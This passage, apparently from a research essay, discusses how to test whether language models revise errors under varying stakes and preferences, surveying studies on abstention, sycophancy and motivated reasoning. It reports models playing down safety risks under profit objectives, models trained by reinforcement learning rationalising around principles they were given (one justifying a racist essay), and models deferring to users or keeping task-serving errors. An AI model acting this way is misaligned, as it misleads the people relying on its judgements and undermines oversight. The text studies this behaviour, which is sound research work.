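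Checking an answer mostly takes time for a person, while a model uses tokens. Whether the model limits its token use depends on its training, for example on whether its developer rewarded short answers. An experimenter can add an explicit penalty for checking by deducting points for each use of a calculator.

The rule does not count the one point earned by a repaired answer. Including it makes the benefit of checking (1 − p) × d × (1 + L), which is 0.10 for L = 1 and 0.55 for L = 10, and the model should still check only when L = 10. The table gives this model's average scores, assuming a check never makes a right answer wrong.

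| Loss L | Confidence needed to answer | Answer at once | Check, then answer | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −9.10 | −4.25 | 0 |

Abstaining scores better than checking whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is above 15, including at 100. If an experimenter allows abstention and sets a huge penalty, a sensible model has no reason to recheck its answer. A test of revision should either remove the option to abstain or keep the penalty in the range where checking scores best, which is between 3 and 15 here.

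Real checks also spoil some right answers. If a check overturns a right answer with probability f, its benefit, not counting the effort of checking, is (1 + L) × ((1 − p) × d − p × f). With p = 0.9 and d = 0.5, this is negative when f exceeds about 5.6%, and a higher L then makes checking more harmful. When asked "Are you sure?" about its yes/no answers, GPT-4o overturned 11.3% of the right ones and about 29% of the wrong ones. If 90% of its answers were right and L were 10, it would lose about 0.8 points per question by reviewing them this way. A model that leaves its answer alone when the stakes rise may therefore be acting sensibly.

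### What higher stakes can change

If d is near zero, raising L can't improve the answer. Higher stakes might make the model write a longer check, but the check would end in the same number. A model that has a high d but seldom checks should give more right answers as L rises.

Several commercial models have a setting for reasoning effort, so an experimenter can test whether extra checking helps without relying on points to motivate the model. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) compared the reference lists that GPT-5.5 produced for 1,000 papers at low and high effort. The average share of verified references rose from 78.3% to 84.8%, although some of the gain may come from a shift towards better-known publications.

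*The Future of Facts* (2026) found no such gain when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 had to produce facts. In one group of questions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 at both low and medium effort, and Gemini 3 went from 0.65 to 0.64. Presumably a model that never learned a fact can't recover it by thinking longer. Extra effort did make GPT-5.4 more likely to approve statements in that group. Its score rose from 0.82 to 0.90 on correct statements and fell from 0.64 to 0.61 on incorrect ones.

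If more effort corrects an error and a higher L doesn't, then d is above zero, and the stated stakes aren't getting the model to do the checking. Without that comparison, an answer that stays the same as L rises is weak evidence about the cause. For example, a model might answer 76 whether a wrong count loses one point or ten because it lacks the ability to count correctly, because it habitually commits to its answer, because it already checks as thoroughly as it can at the lower stakes, or because it ignores the points.

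If the stakes are too low, raising them can leave an agent's answer unchanged even when its commitment is motivated. Suppose finishing is worth 5 points to the agent whose task counts as finished if the stock exceeds 70. It gives 76 a 10% chance of being right and 60 a 90% chance. With a penalty of L for a wrong answer, keeping 76 earns 5 + 0.1 − 0.9L on average and changing to 60 earns 0.9 − 0.1L, so the agent does better by keeping 76 until L passes 5.25. An experiment that raised L from 1 to 5 would show no change.

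The experimenter can at least rule out a simple lack of ability by raising the stakes only on errors that the model reliably catches when shown them on their own.

### Paying people for correct answers

Political scientists have raised the stakes for accuracy to study a similar question in people. In a 1988 national survey, only about 30% of strong Democrats said that unemployment had improved since 1980, under a Republican president, compared with over 80% of strong Republicans. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. The two groups may have held different beliefs, or they may have given the answer that suited their party.

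Prior, Sood and Khanna cite these figures in *You Cannot be Serious* (2015), where they tried to separate the two possibilities by paying people for correct answers. They asked a national sample of Americans five factual questions, mostly about economic conditions, in 2004 and did the same with another sample in 2008. In the first study (618 people), a random group could earn $1 for each correct answer. In the second (1,511 people), one third could earn $2 per correct answer, and another third read an appeal stressing how much accurate answers would help the research. Both the payments and the appeal significantly reduced the differences between the parties' answers.

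Payment gives people no new information about unemployment, so if it changes their answers, they must have had a better answer available, or at least a less partisan way of guessing. Prior and colleagues consider that some people may know the inconvenient figure but report one that suits their party better, while others may not know it and infer that the economy is doing badly because the other party is in power. The surveys offered no "don't know" option, which makes it hard to tell these two groups apart.

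Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, reached a similar result with a different payment scheme. According to a Marginal Revolution blog post about the research, *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), people in the first experiment entered a raffle for a gift card, and their chances rose with the number of correct answers. Bullock and colleagues also paid for "don't know" answers. Small payments for correct and "don't know" answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and people often recognised that they didn't know. Paying for "don't know" works like the zero for abstaining in the scoring rule above, because it lets people stop guessing without being worse off.

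Democrats and Republicans had opposite preferences about the same facts, so the researchers could see that the errors people made when they weren't paid for accuracy leaned towards their own party, which carelessness alone would not explain. A test on a single model lacks this comparison. If one model corrects one wrong answer when the stakes are raised, that shows only that it had been checking too little.

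Payment can't supply knowledge that people lack, and the same limit should apply to models. Fewer than 3% of people could estimate the poverty rate to within one percentage point, and no payment would have taught the others the figure. Timing may matter too. People were offered the payments before they answered, and Tetlock's warnings worked only if they came early, so stating the stakes after the model has answered may have a weaker effect than stating them at the start. The design should include both versions.

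Prior and colleagues also checked whether participants had noticed the treatments. The median time on the screen was 9 seconds for the control group, 22 seconds for people who saw the appeal and 30 seconds for people offered money. The last two groups had more text, so the longer times may show only that they read it. Any experiment on stakes still needs such a check, and it matters more for models, since we already know that people care about money.

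### Whether models react to stated penalties

Most experiments on stated penalties measure how often a model abstains. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The penalty was 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and a control prompt had none. The questions came from grade-school mathematics, medical exam and graduate-level science datasets.

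The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong loses an average of 9.1 points per question, but would score 0 if it never answered. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better, and some models became less accurate at higher penalties.

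Mohamadi and colleagues call this an ingrained behaviour rather than a missing capability, because training with the penalty changes it. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics, each with a different penalty. The copy trained without a penalty gave wrong answers 11.4% of the time. A penalty of 1 cut this to 6.25%, while right answers fell only from about 88.6% to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but that copy abstained on 34% of the problems.

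A single model trained on varying penalties, with the current one stated in each prompt, abstained more as the penalty rose, but its abstention rate spanned only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separately trained copies. Stating a penalty in the prompt is therefore a weak substitute for training a model under that penalty. The training also did not make the models better at correcting their mistakes. The share of right answers never rose, so the errors mostly turned into abstentions.

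Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked for the model's confidence in its answer, which shows whether a model acts on its own estimate, accurate or not. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and used three question sets, the hardest of which was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Neither the stated confidence nor the abstention rate changed much with the penalty. Explicitly telling the model to use its confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

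On the hardest set, at penalties of 10 or more, the ten models' decisions matched the L/(1 + L) rule in 12% to 62% of cases. When Wang and colleagues applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence, scores adjusted for the size of the penalty rose from −0.688 to −0.004 for GPT-5-nano and from −0.517 to −0.169 for Gemini 3 Flash. They take these gains as a sign that the confidence ratings contain useful information that the models fail to use.

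The scores support a narrower conclusion. All ten models still scored below 0 after the correction, so each would have done better by never answering. GPT-4.1-mini's average stated confidence was 91%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 points. A model that states 95% confidence and answers at a penalty of 10 is applying the rule correctly to a bad estimate. The experiment doesn't separate that failure from a failure to react to the penalty, though a model that reacted should at least have abstained more as the penalty rose to 100.

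*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) analyzed these failures in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, for a total of 12 versions. The prompts stated a threshold t. Abstaining earned t points, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0. The best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to losses of 1, 3 and 9 under the earlier scoring.

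One line about the format of the reply affected abstention far more than the stakes did. At a threshold of 0.75, the instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention was already 93% at the lower threshold, so it had little room to rise, but even without the line the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. An experimenter who had compared a plain prompt with one that both stated the stakes and mentioned the option to abstain would have seen a large effect and credited it to the stakes.

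Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was right and asked whether to submit it or abstain, so that a poor estimate could no longer explain a poor decision. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold changed their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

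Other studies have found that models respond somewhat to stated stakes. Moon's review of them mentions four frontier models that abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than if they had never answered. In another study, GPT-4o abstained more as an instructed threshold rose, but it already declined 47% of questions when it needed only 10% confidence to answer. Stated stakes can therefore change a model's behavior, at least if the model is large, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the wording, so an experimenter can't assume that a given model will respond.

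*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied the stakes from one question to the next instead of within a question. Half of its 15,000 questions have an answer, and the other half call for a refusal, for example because the question rests on a false premise. Language models picked, from groups of four questions, the ones where a failure would do the most and the least harm, and Lei and colleagues used these choices to calculate a penalty L for each error. They also deducted 2 points for refusing a question that has an answer, which lowers the confidence needed to answer from L/(1 + L) to (L − 2)/(1 + L), or from 91% to 73% when L = 10.

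Better problem-solving didn't guarantee a better score among the 20 models. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly, and GPT-5 only 60.8%. But GPT-5.6 Sol correctly refused 62.4% of the questions that called for it, against 79.6% for GPT-5, and its overall score on a scale from 0 to 1 was slightly lower (0.730 against 0.735). Turning on reasoning had a similar effect. MiMo V2.5 rose from 60.5% to 73.7% on answerable questions but fell from 82.1% to 57.6% on refusals, and its overall score fell from 0.748 to 0.691. The stakes are set in the scoring, so these results show how well a model's usual behaviour suits them, not how it would react if someone raised them.

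All of these studies assume that the stakes should change what a model does but not what it believes. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on six small models. Each model read a description of a situation, such as a student who had passed none of their first-year courses, and estimated the probability of an outcome, such as dropping out. In a new conversation, the model was given the same evidence along with the costs of acting needlessly and of failing to act, and it gave both a probability and a decision.

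The costs are irrelevant to whether the student will drop out, but they changed the models' estimates. When prompts asked for a decision without written reasoning, the probabilities moved by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random sampling would produce. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions also contradicted the probability the model had just given. Written reasoning reduced these contradictions to 5–8% in three of the larger models.

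This complicates any test that counts a changed answer as a sign of careful checking. If mentioning a large loss shifts a model's beliefs directly, some wrong answers will become right and some right answers will become wrong without any extra checking. The experimenter must again include correct solutions in the test to see whether the stakes improve d′ or only make the model more willing to change its answers.

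### Testing revision under higher stakes

None of these studies raises the stakes and then measures whether a model corrects a wrong conclusion it has already reached, and apparently no other published study does either. Abstention is a poor substitute for that measurement, because a model can abstain without finding its error, and a model that never abstains might still check its work more carefully when the stakes are higher.

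The closest experiment measures the quality of first answers. In *Prompting Science Report 3*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) offered models tips and made threats before asking them 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. According to Ukranews' news report on the study, *ChatGPT is no longer afraid of your threats*, the tips ranged from $1,000 to $1 trillion, the threats included harm to a puppy, and neither affected performance. Meincke and colleagues note that performance on individual questions sometimes changed dramatically and unpredictably with the wording.

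The result fits nearly every explanation. The questions are so hard that experts with PhDs in the relevant field get only 65% of the science questions right, so more checking may not have helped. A model also has no obvious use for a trillion dollars, and it may have learned that such offers in a prompt are never real. The study shows that dramatic wording is not a reliable way to make stakes matter to a model.

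A usable test therefore has to begin with a positive control, a case where the model should react to the stakes unless it is indifferent to them. For example, the model could get fresh multiplication problems that it solves correctly about 90% of the time unaided, with a 0.3-point deduction each time it uses a calculator. The calculator removes nearly every error, so under the scoring rules it adds about 0.1 × (1 + L) points per problem before the deduction, which is 0.2 when L = 1 and 1.1 when L = 10. A model that reacts to the stakes should mostly ignore the calculator in the first case and use it in the second. If its use of the calculator doesn't change, the stated points aren't affecting its behavior, and a null result in the main test would be uninformative.

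The main test then gives the model the same kind of problem with its own wrong answer already in the conversation, and asks for a final answer under the same scoring. The control should be this similar to the main test because Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 responded to a threshold in one task and hardly at all in a similar one. If the higher penalty makes the model use the calculator on fresh problems but not on problems it has already answered, its earlier answer is interfering, which is evidence of commitment. The motive calculation above still applies, so the experimenter should try several penalties before attributing the commitment to habit.

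The prompts should differ only in the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. A sentence such as "mistakes here are very costly" may lead the model to check its answer only because similar sentences come before careful work in the training data, much as "Wait" comes before retractions. If both prompts contain the sentence "a wrong answer loses L points" and only L changes, any reaction to the wording will appear in both, and the difference in the model's behavior will reflect the size of the penalty.

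## Changing which conclusion the model has reason to favour

The fifth test varies the conclusion stakes, meaning what the system gains if one particular conclusion stands, while keeping the penalty for a wrong answer fixed. It is the most direct test of motive among the five.

In half of the runs of the pencil example, the agent's task counts as finished once the stock exceeds 70, and in the other half once it falls below 70. The agent's wrong answer of 76 therefore helps it finish in the first half and keeps it from finishing in the second. If the agent corrects 76 more often in the second half, its revisions depend on whether the conclusion helps it finish.

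### Measuring the asymmetry

A full test uses many errors, some of which support the favoured conclusion and some of which go against it. The experimenter measures how often the model revises each kind, then does the same with a control model that has no preference:

Asymmetry = (R_against − R_for) in the test model − (R_against − R_for) in the control model

R_against is the revision rate for errors that go against the favoured conclusion, and R_for is the rate for errors that support it. The figures in the table are invented.

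| | Errors against the favoured conclusion | Errors supporting it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test model | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Control model | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

The asymmetry is 25 − 5 = 20 points. The control is needed because one kind of error may be easier to spot than the other. For instance, a slip that inflates a stock count may look odder than one that shrinks it.

The test model revised 5 percentage points more of the unwelcome errors than the control did, and 15 points fewer of the welcome ones. Most of the asymmetry therefore comes from revising fewer welcome errors. A model that only searched harder for faults in unwelcome conclusions could have the same asymmetry and correct more errors overall than the control.

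With 100 errors in each of the four cells, the asymmetry has a standard error of about 10 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 39 points. With 400 errors per cell, the standard error is about 5 points.

As in the earlier tests, the experimenter should include correct solutions of both kinds, because a model that abandons every unwelcome number without checking it would also show a high asymmetry.

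The experimenter should reveal the threshold only after the error is in the conversation. If the model sees the threshold from the start, it may make different mistakes, and the two sets of errors would no longer be comparable.

Varying the reward for finishing helps distinguish a motive from a reaction to the wording. With the previous section's probabilities (10% for 76, 90% for 60) and a penalty of 5 points for a wrong answer, the agent does better by keeping 76 only if finishing earns more than 4.8 points. A motivated agent should therefore drop 76 when finishing earns 1 point and keep it when finishing earns 25. A model that reacts to the phrase "counts as finished" should behave much the same in both cases.

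An experimenter can give the model a preference through an instruction, a training reward, an assigned persona or a user's stated view, but each of these also changes something besides the preference.

### Preferences from instructions

Eric So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, asked eight reasoning models to act as a financial assistant for a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read one document in which a company expert gave a reassuring account of a possible safety problem. In one document, workplace incidents had risen from 1 to 2 to 4 over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that 4 was still below the threshold for telling the board. In some runs, the prompt also set maximising profitability as the primary objective and included a warning against both needless escalation and missed risks.

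Over 3,600 trials, this addition raised the rate at which the models accepted the reassurance by 6.8 percentage points. They recommended telling the board in 60.5% of trials, down from 74.4%. With or without the profit objective, they acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of their reasoning traces, so they had not overlooked it. But the share of traces in which they used financial arguments to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%, and the share in which they used them to support escalation fell from 56.0% to 46.1%. The effect varied widely between models, and was about 21 points for o4-mini and absent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

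The documents were deliberately ambiguous. When a danger was unambiguous, every model escalated it, whatever its objective. This fits Kunda's view that a preference can influence a conclusion only when there is room to argue for it. Because of the ambiguity, most of the judgements were neither right nor wrong, so the experiment measured bias in a first judgement, not failure to correct an error.

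The main confound is obedience, because a model that puts profit first on a close call may only be following the prompt. So's counterargument is that a safety objective produced no shift, although an obedient model should have followed that objective too. The evidence comes from a second experiment, which used four models and about 360 trials per objective and left out the warnings about escalation.

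| Objective in the prompt | Change in acceptance of the reassurance, in points |
|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 |
| Aligned with stakeholders | +6.4 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

The safety objective's zero effect is weak evidence against the models simply following instructions. In the main experiment, every prompt listed company policies, including one that called for telling the board about worrying safety trends. If the second experiment kept those policies, a safety objective added little to them, and an obedient model would have had little reason to change. "Reasonable diligence" favours no particular conclusion, yet it moved the models nearly as much as profit did, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Some of the shift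 may therefore come from businesslike instructions in general. A better control would reverse the stakes, for example by having the company sell safety inspections and earn money from every confirmed hazard.

In a follow-up with ten trials per condition, high reasoning effort reduced the profit objective's effect on o4-mini from about 20 points to 3. More reasoning should not have helped if the model had been using it to build excuses. The result suggests that the model quickly associates profit with reassurance and that further reasoning corrects this, though the sample is too small to rely on.

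### Preferences from training

Training can give a model a preference that the test prompt doesn't mention or even forbids, so acting on that preference can't be mere obedience to the prompt. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, did this with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. They trained five copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model. They rewarded one copy for complying with harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, and each of the other four for recommending either the safe option, the risky option, a small payoff now or a larger payoff later.

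In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and the best and worst served as examples of what to do and what to avoid. Howe and Carroll then gave the models new questions and a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite of the trained behaviour. For example, the copy that had learned to comply with harmful requests was told to consider the user's intent and the possible risks.

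The models followed the constitution less as training went on. Early in training, their justifications mostly applied the principles. Later, the models reinterpreted the principles or played down the harm so that the answer they had learned to give seemed to comply. One model reasoned that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism. Another had instructions to choose the greatest long-term benefit but took the immediate payoff, arguing that "I may not even need it in a year".

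Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the average rating rose in all five settings. One of the two researchers rated 50 examples by hand and matched the model's score exactly in 27 cases and within one point in 46. The ratings aren't independent of the disobedience, because the rating model was shown the constitution and almost any argument for breaking it is likely to look strained. Howe and Carroll also ran each experiment only once, so we don't know how much the curves would vary between runs.

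The paired settings are the most informative part of the design. One copy of the model learned to prefer safe options and defended them when the constitution called for risky ones. Another copy learned to prefer risky options and defended them when the constitution called for safe ones. The original model's views about risk can't explain both results.

The prompt format probably accounts for some of the effect. In the four settings with choices, Howe and Carroll asked the model what it believed the correct response was before having it work through the principles, so at least part of the rationalising may have come from stating an answer first. GPT-4 answered in the same order when it denied that 9677 is prime and then invented a factor. When Howe and Carroll told the models to follow the constitution directly, the models complied more on average, though in most settings compliance still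 fell over training.

Training can also create a habit instead of a goal. The reward depended on the recommendation, so a model could learn to recommend the delayed payoff by reflex and then write whatever text leads there. To test this, an experimenter could put arithmetic slips into the comparison of payoffs, some favouring the delayed option and some the immediate one. If the copy trained to favour delay left the slips that favour delay uncorrected, and the copy trained to favour the immediate payoff left the others, the preference would have spread to behaviour that training never rewarded.

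The oppositely trained copy is a good control because both copies have had the same amount of training, which may have affected their arithmetic. But it also has a preference, so if the two preferences are equally strong, the asymmetry between the copies will be about twice that between either copy and a neutral model.

### Preferences from a persona

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, prompted OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B to summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court under different personas: a judge, a prosecutor or an attorney for one of the parties. In a preliminary check on o1, another model scored each summary for bias from 0 to 10, based on the legal points in an expert's summary that it left out. Compared with the judge's average of 6.5, the prosecutor's summaries scored 0.15 higher and those of the three kinds of attorney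 about 0.5 higher.

The differences between roles are small compared with the judge's score, so most of the score seems to reflect how much any summary leaves out. The attorney prompts also asked for arguments that support the client. A model that selected such arguments was following instructions, so its summary is weak evidence of what it would conclude if asked who was right. Cho and colleagues included balancing instructions, such as anticipating counterarguments, but the summaries still tended to favour the assigned side.

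Political personas produce a similar pattern in judgements. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models whether they endorsed messages that use persuasion techniques. Models in the role of a neutral social media user generally did not endorse them. With left- or right-leaning personas, their endorsements became more polarised, particularly for the persuasive messages.

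A model asked to play a partisan has to predict how a partisan would answer, and its training data contain plenty of text by partisans. It could therefore reproduce their bias accurately without any stake in the conclusion. A persona implies beliefs as well as goals, so prompting the model to answer as a right-leaning user changes both what it assumes that user knows about the economy and what it assumes they want.

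*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four experiments on political opinions with ten models, using the cues that psychologists and political scientists use on people instead of personas. In one of the original experiments, people who expected to justify their party allegiance moved towards their party's position on an energy law. No model's responses correlated strongly with the human pattern in any experiment. In a separate check, adding demographic personas to one experiment also failed to reproduce the human results.

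This negative result has limits. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to allow a comparison on all four experiments. A model without a persona also has no party, so asking it to justify its party allegiance may give it no reason to favour any conclusion. Pate and colleagues note that earlier work with personas did find motivated patterns. An experimenter who finds no asymmetry should therefore check that the model has the intended preference, for example by letting it choose directly between finishing the task and leaving it unfinished when the two options are otherwise equal. If its choices don't follow the supposed preference, there is no preference whose effect the test could measure.

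### When the user has the preference

Suppose the user installs the preference by writing "I think 76 is right." If the model then keeps 76, it may be deferring to the user without any stake of its own in the number. *Pander Score* (2026) measures this kind of deference in 18 models. It asks about the same proposition in wordings that imply different levels of confidence on the user's part, and fits a line for each model and proposition:

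c = α + β · s

Here s is the confidence that the user's wording implies, c is the confidence that the model expresses in reply, and α accounts for how plausible the model already finds the proposition. If the model's confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.62 when the user's rises from 0.2 to 0.8, β is 0.2. A model that ignores the user's view has a β of 0. The model's overall score is an average of its β values, with more weight on propositions that have more prompts. Researchers can also compare a model's internal activations on paired prompts with and without a hint, as *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) does.

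A positive slope isn't always a fault, because the user may have relevant knowledge. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats sycophancy on factual questions as moving towards the user's belief more than that belief justifies as evidence. In ordinary conversation, nobody knows exactly how strong that evidence is. *BASIL* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework with measures that separate deference from rational updating without needing correct answers.

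In the pencil test, the experimenter can word the user's message so that it gives the model less evidence about the stock. "I hope it's 76" expresses a wish and gives almost no evidence, whereas "I counted 76" is a report that the model should take seriously.

The experimenter can also vary the user's view and the threshold independently, so that finishing the task sometimes requires the number the user favours and sometimes the other number. A deferential model will keep 76 when the user favours it, whatever the threshold. A model motivated to finish will keep 76 when finishing requires it, even if the user favours 60. Both influences may operate at once, and testing all four combinations of view and threshold lets the experimenter estimate each separately.

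A model might defer to a user because deference serves a goal, such as winning approval. If the user says they are pleased when someone proves them wrong, contradicting them becomes the way to win approval, so a model with that goal should do it more often.

### Different beliefs can imitate a motive

Critics in the 1970s objected that prior beliefs can make even a reasoner who wants only the truth look motivated. This objection still applies to many experiments.

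Suppose a shop manager thinks there is an 80% chance that the stock exceeds 70. A stock report comes from either a careful clerk, who is right 90% of the time, or a careless one, who is right half the time, and the manager considers the two equally likely. If the report puts the stock above 70, the probability that the clerk was careful is

P(careful | "above 70") = 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 0.60

where 0.74 = 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 is the chance that a careful clerk would say so. If the report puts the stock below 70, the figure is 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 0.34. The manager trusts the expected report far more than the unexpected one and has made no mistake. A second manager, who thinks there is only a 20% chance that the stock exceeds 70, would trust the reports the other way round. To an observer, each would seem to be defending a favourite conclusion.

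Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, apply this objection to two standard designs. In outcome switching, participants read about identical methods that reach either a politically welcome or an unwelcome result. In party cues, participants see identical information endorsed by either a friendly or an opposing source. Both designs change more than the motive. Participants usually also find an unwelcome result improbable, and they may see an opposing party as less reliable. Tappin and colleagues conclude that the designs often can't show that motivation caused the difference in participants' responses.

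James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised the same problem in a 2019 review of research on opinions about climate change. When people who doubt climate change reject a scientific report, they may be protecting a political identity, or they may be trying to be accurate but trust different sources.

The objection also applies to language models. If a model rejects errors that make a policy look bad and keeps errors that make it look good, it may have learned from its training data that the policy works. The asymmetry could come from that belief, so it would not prove a motive by itself.

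### Measuring beliefs and randomising preferences

One way to separate the effects of preference and prior belief is to measure the prior belief and look at cases where the two conflict. According to PsyPost, Tappin and colleagues did this with supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, some of whom expected the other candidate to win. People changed their beliefs most readily when new polls matched the result they wanted, and showed little sign of giving extra weight to polls that matched the result they expected.

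Researchers can also assign the preference at random, so that it can't be related to what people already know. Tyler Hubeny and colleagues did this with more than 600 Americans, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*. They gave participants a sham personality test, assigned them at random to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, and asked them to judge statements, including one about which country had produced more Nobel Prize winners. Participants were more likely to accept statements that flattered their team. Using signal detection theory, the researchers found that team assignment changed participants' threshold for accepting a statement. The same analysis applied to models would show whether a preference changes d′, c or both.

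In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) also randomised the order of information. A Bayesian reasoner should reach the same belief whatever the order, but if a preference distorts how people process evidence, it should matter more when they acquire it before the evidence than after. In the first study, learning which party supported a ballot proposition had no more effect before the arguments than after them. In the second, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the evidence, those arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it. The gap was nearly 12% when they knew their side beforehand.

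Models also react to order for other reasons. For example, changing the order of answer options has shifted their criterion. An experiment that moves the threshold from before the evidence to after it should therefore include a control condition that moves a neutral sentence of the same length in the same way.

Little and Nunnari also describe a design by the economist Michael Thaler that prevents prior beliefs from explaining why people trust one message more than another. He asked people for their median estimate of some quantity, the value they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message from a source that might be wrong, saying that the true value was higher or lower than their median. Each person considered both messages equally probable, so neither gave any reason to doubt the source. In the stock example, a manager who gives 50% to each side of the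 threshold would likewise trust both reports equally. People still trusted the messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted. With a model, the experimenter could ask for a median stock figure, set the threshold at that figure, and randomly vary which side of it lets the model finish the task.

Little and Nunnari also cite Exley and Kessler (2024), who found that people make basic addition errors when the wrong sum leads to a more pleasant belief. This finding weakens the earlier suggestion, based on Kunda's account, that an arithmetic slip like 5 × 16 = 96 cannot be motivated.

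Preferences are easier to randomise in language models than in people. An experimenter can't assign a lifelong Democrat to the other party, so they have to change the evidence or its source. With a model, they can reverse the threshold instead, so that the same model, with the same training, is given the same 76 under both preferences.

The threshold may still give the model information about the answer. A model might infer that whoever set the target at "above 70" expected the stock to reach it, which would make 76 look more plausible. This is a realistic worry, because models in Yamin and colleagues' study changed their probability estimates when the prompt stated the costs of a decision. The experimenter can check by giving the model each threshold without the solution and asking it to estimate how many pencils will be left. If the two estimates differ, the prompt has changed the model's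 beliefs along with its preferences, and the asymmetry will overstate the effect of the preference.

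## Looking for the error inside the model

The tests so far use only what a model writes. An experimenter who can read its activations and token probabilities can run a sixth test, which checks whether the model represents an error while repeating it and when it settled on its answer. In the pencil example, the experimenter would examine the activations while the model writes that each step is correct, and track how early 76 became its most likely answer. Outside researchers can read activations mainly in open-weight models, though some commercial services reveal a limited number of token probabilities.

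### What a probe measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether it contains an error, from the model's activations:

P(error) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one token in one layer, w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The experimenter records h for solutions known to be right or wrong, fits w and b on some of them, and tests the probe on the rest. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model.

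Studies usually report a probe's AUROC, the area under the curve described earlier for graded verdicts, with 0.5 as chance. Even when the AUROC is high, most of a probe's alarms can be false if errors are rare. Suppose a probe catches 80% of wrong solutions and flags 10% of right ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. Among DeepSeek-Chat's 30 wrong and 470 right solutions in Li's study, it would flag 24 of the wrong ones and 47 of the right ones, so two thirds of its alarms would be false.

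A good probe score shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones. That information may not concern the error itself, so the probe needs baselines, such as a classifier that sees only the written text. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the error can be detected from the text alone and the activations add nothing.

Another baseline uses the question alone. Hard questions produce more wrong answers, so a probe can score well by detecting them. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that reads the activations at the end of a programming prompt, before the model writes any code, and predicts whether the code will pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicted this better than chance, but the probe still worked after a correction for length.

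The third baseline is a probe trained on shuffled labels. Each activation list contains thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on a few hundred examples can fit almost any labels. If the experimenter assigns "right" and "wrong" at random, the probe should score about 0.5 on new examples. A higher score means the evaluation is flawed, for example because the experimenter used the test examples to choose the best of 40 layers.

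### Errors that the model represents but doesn't correct

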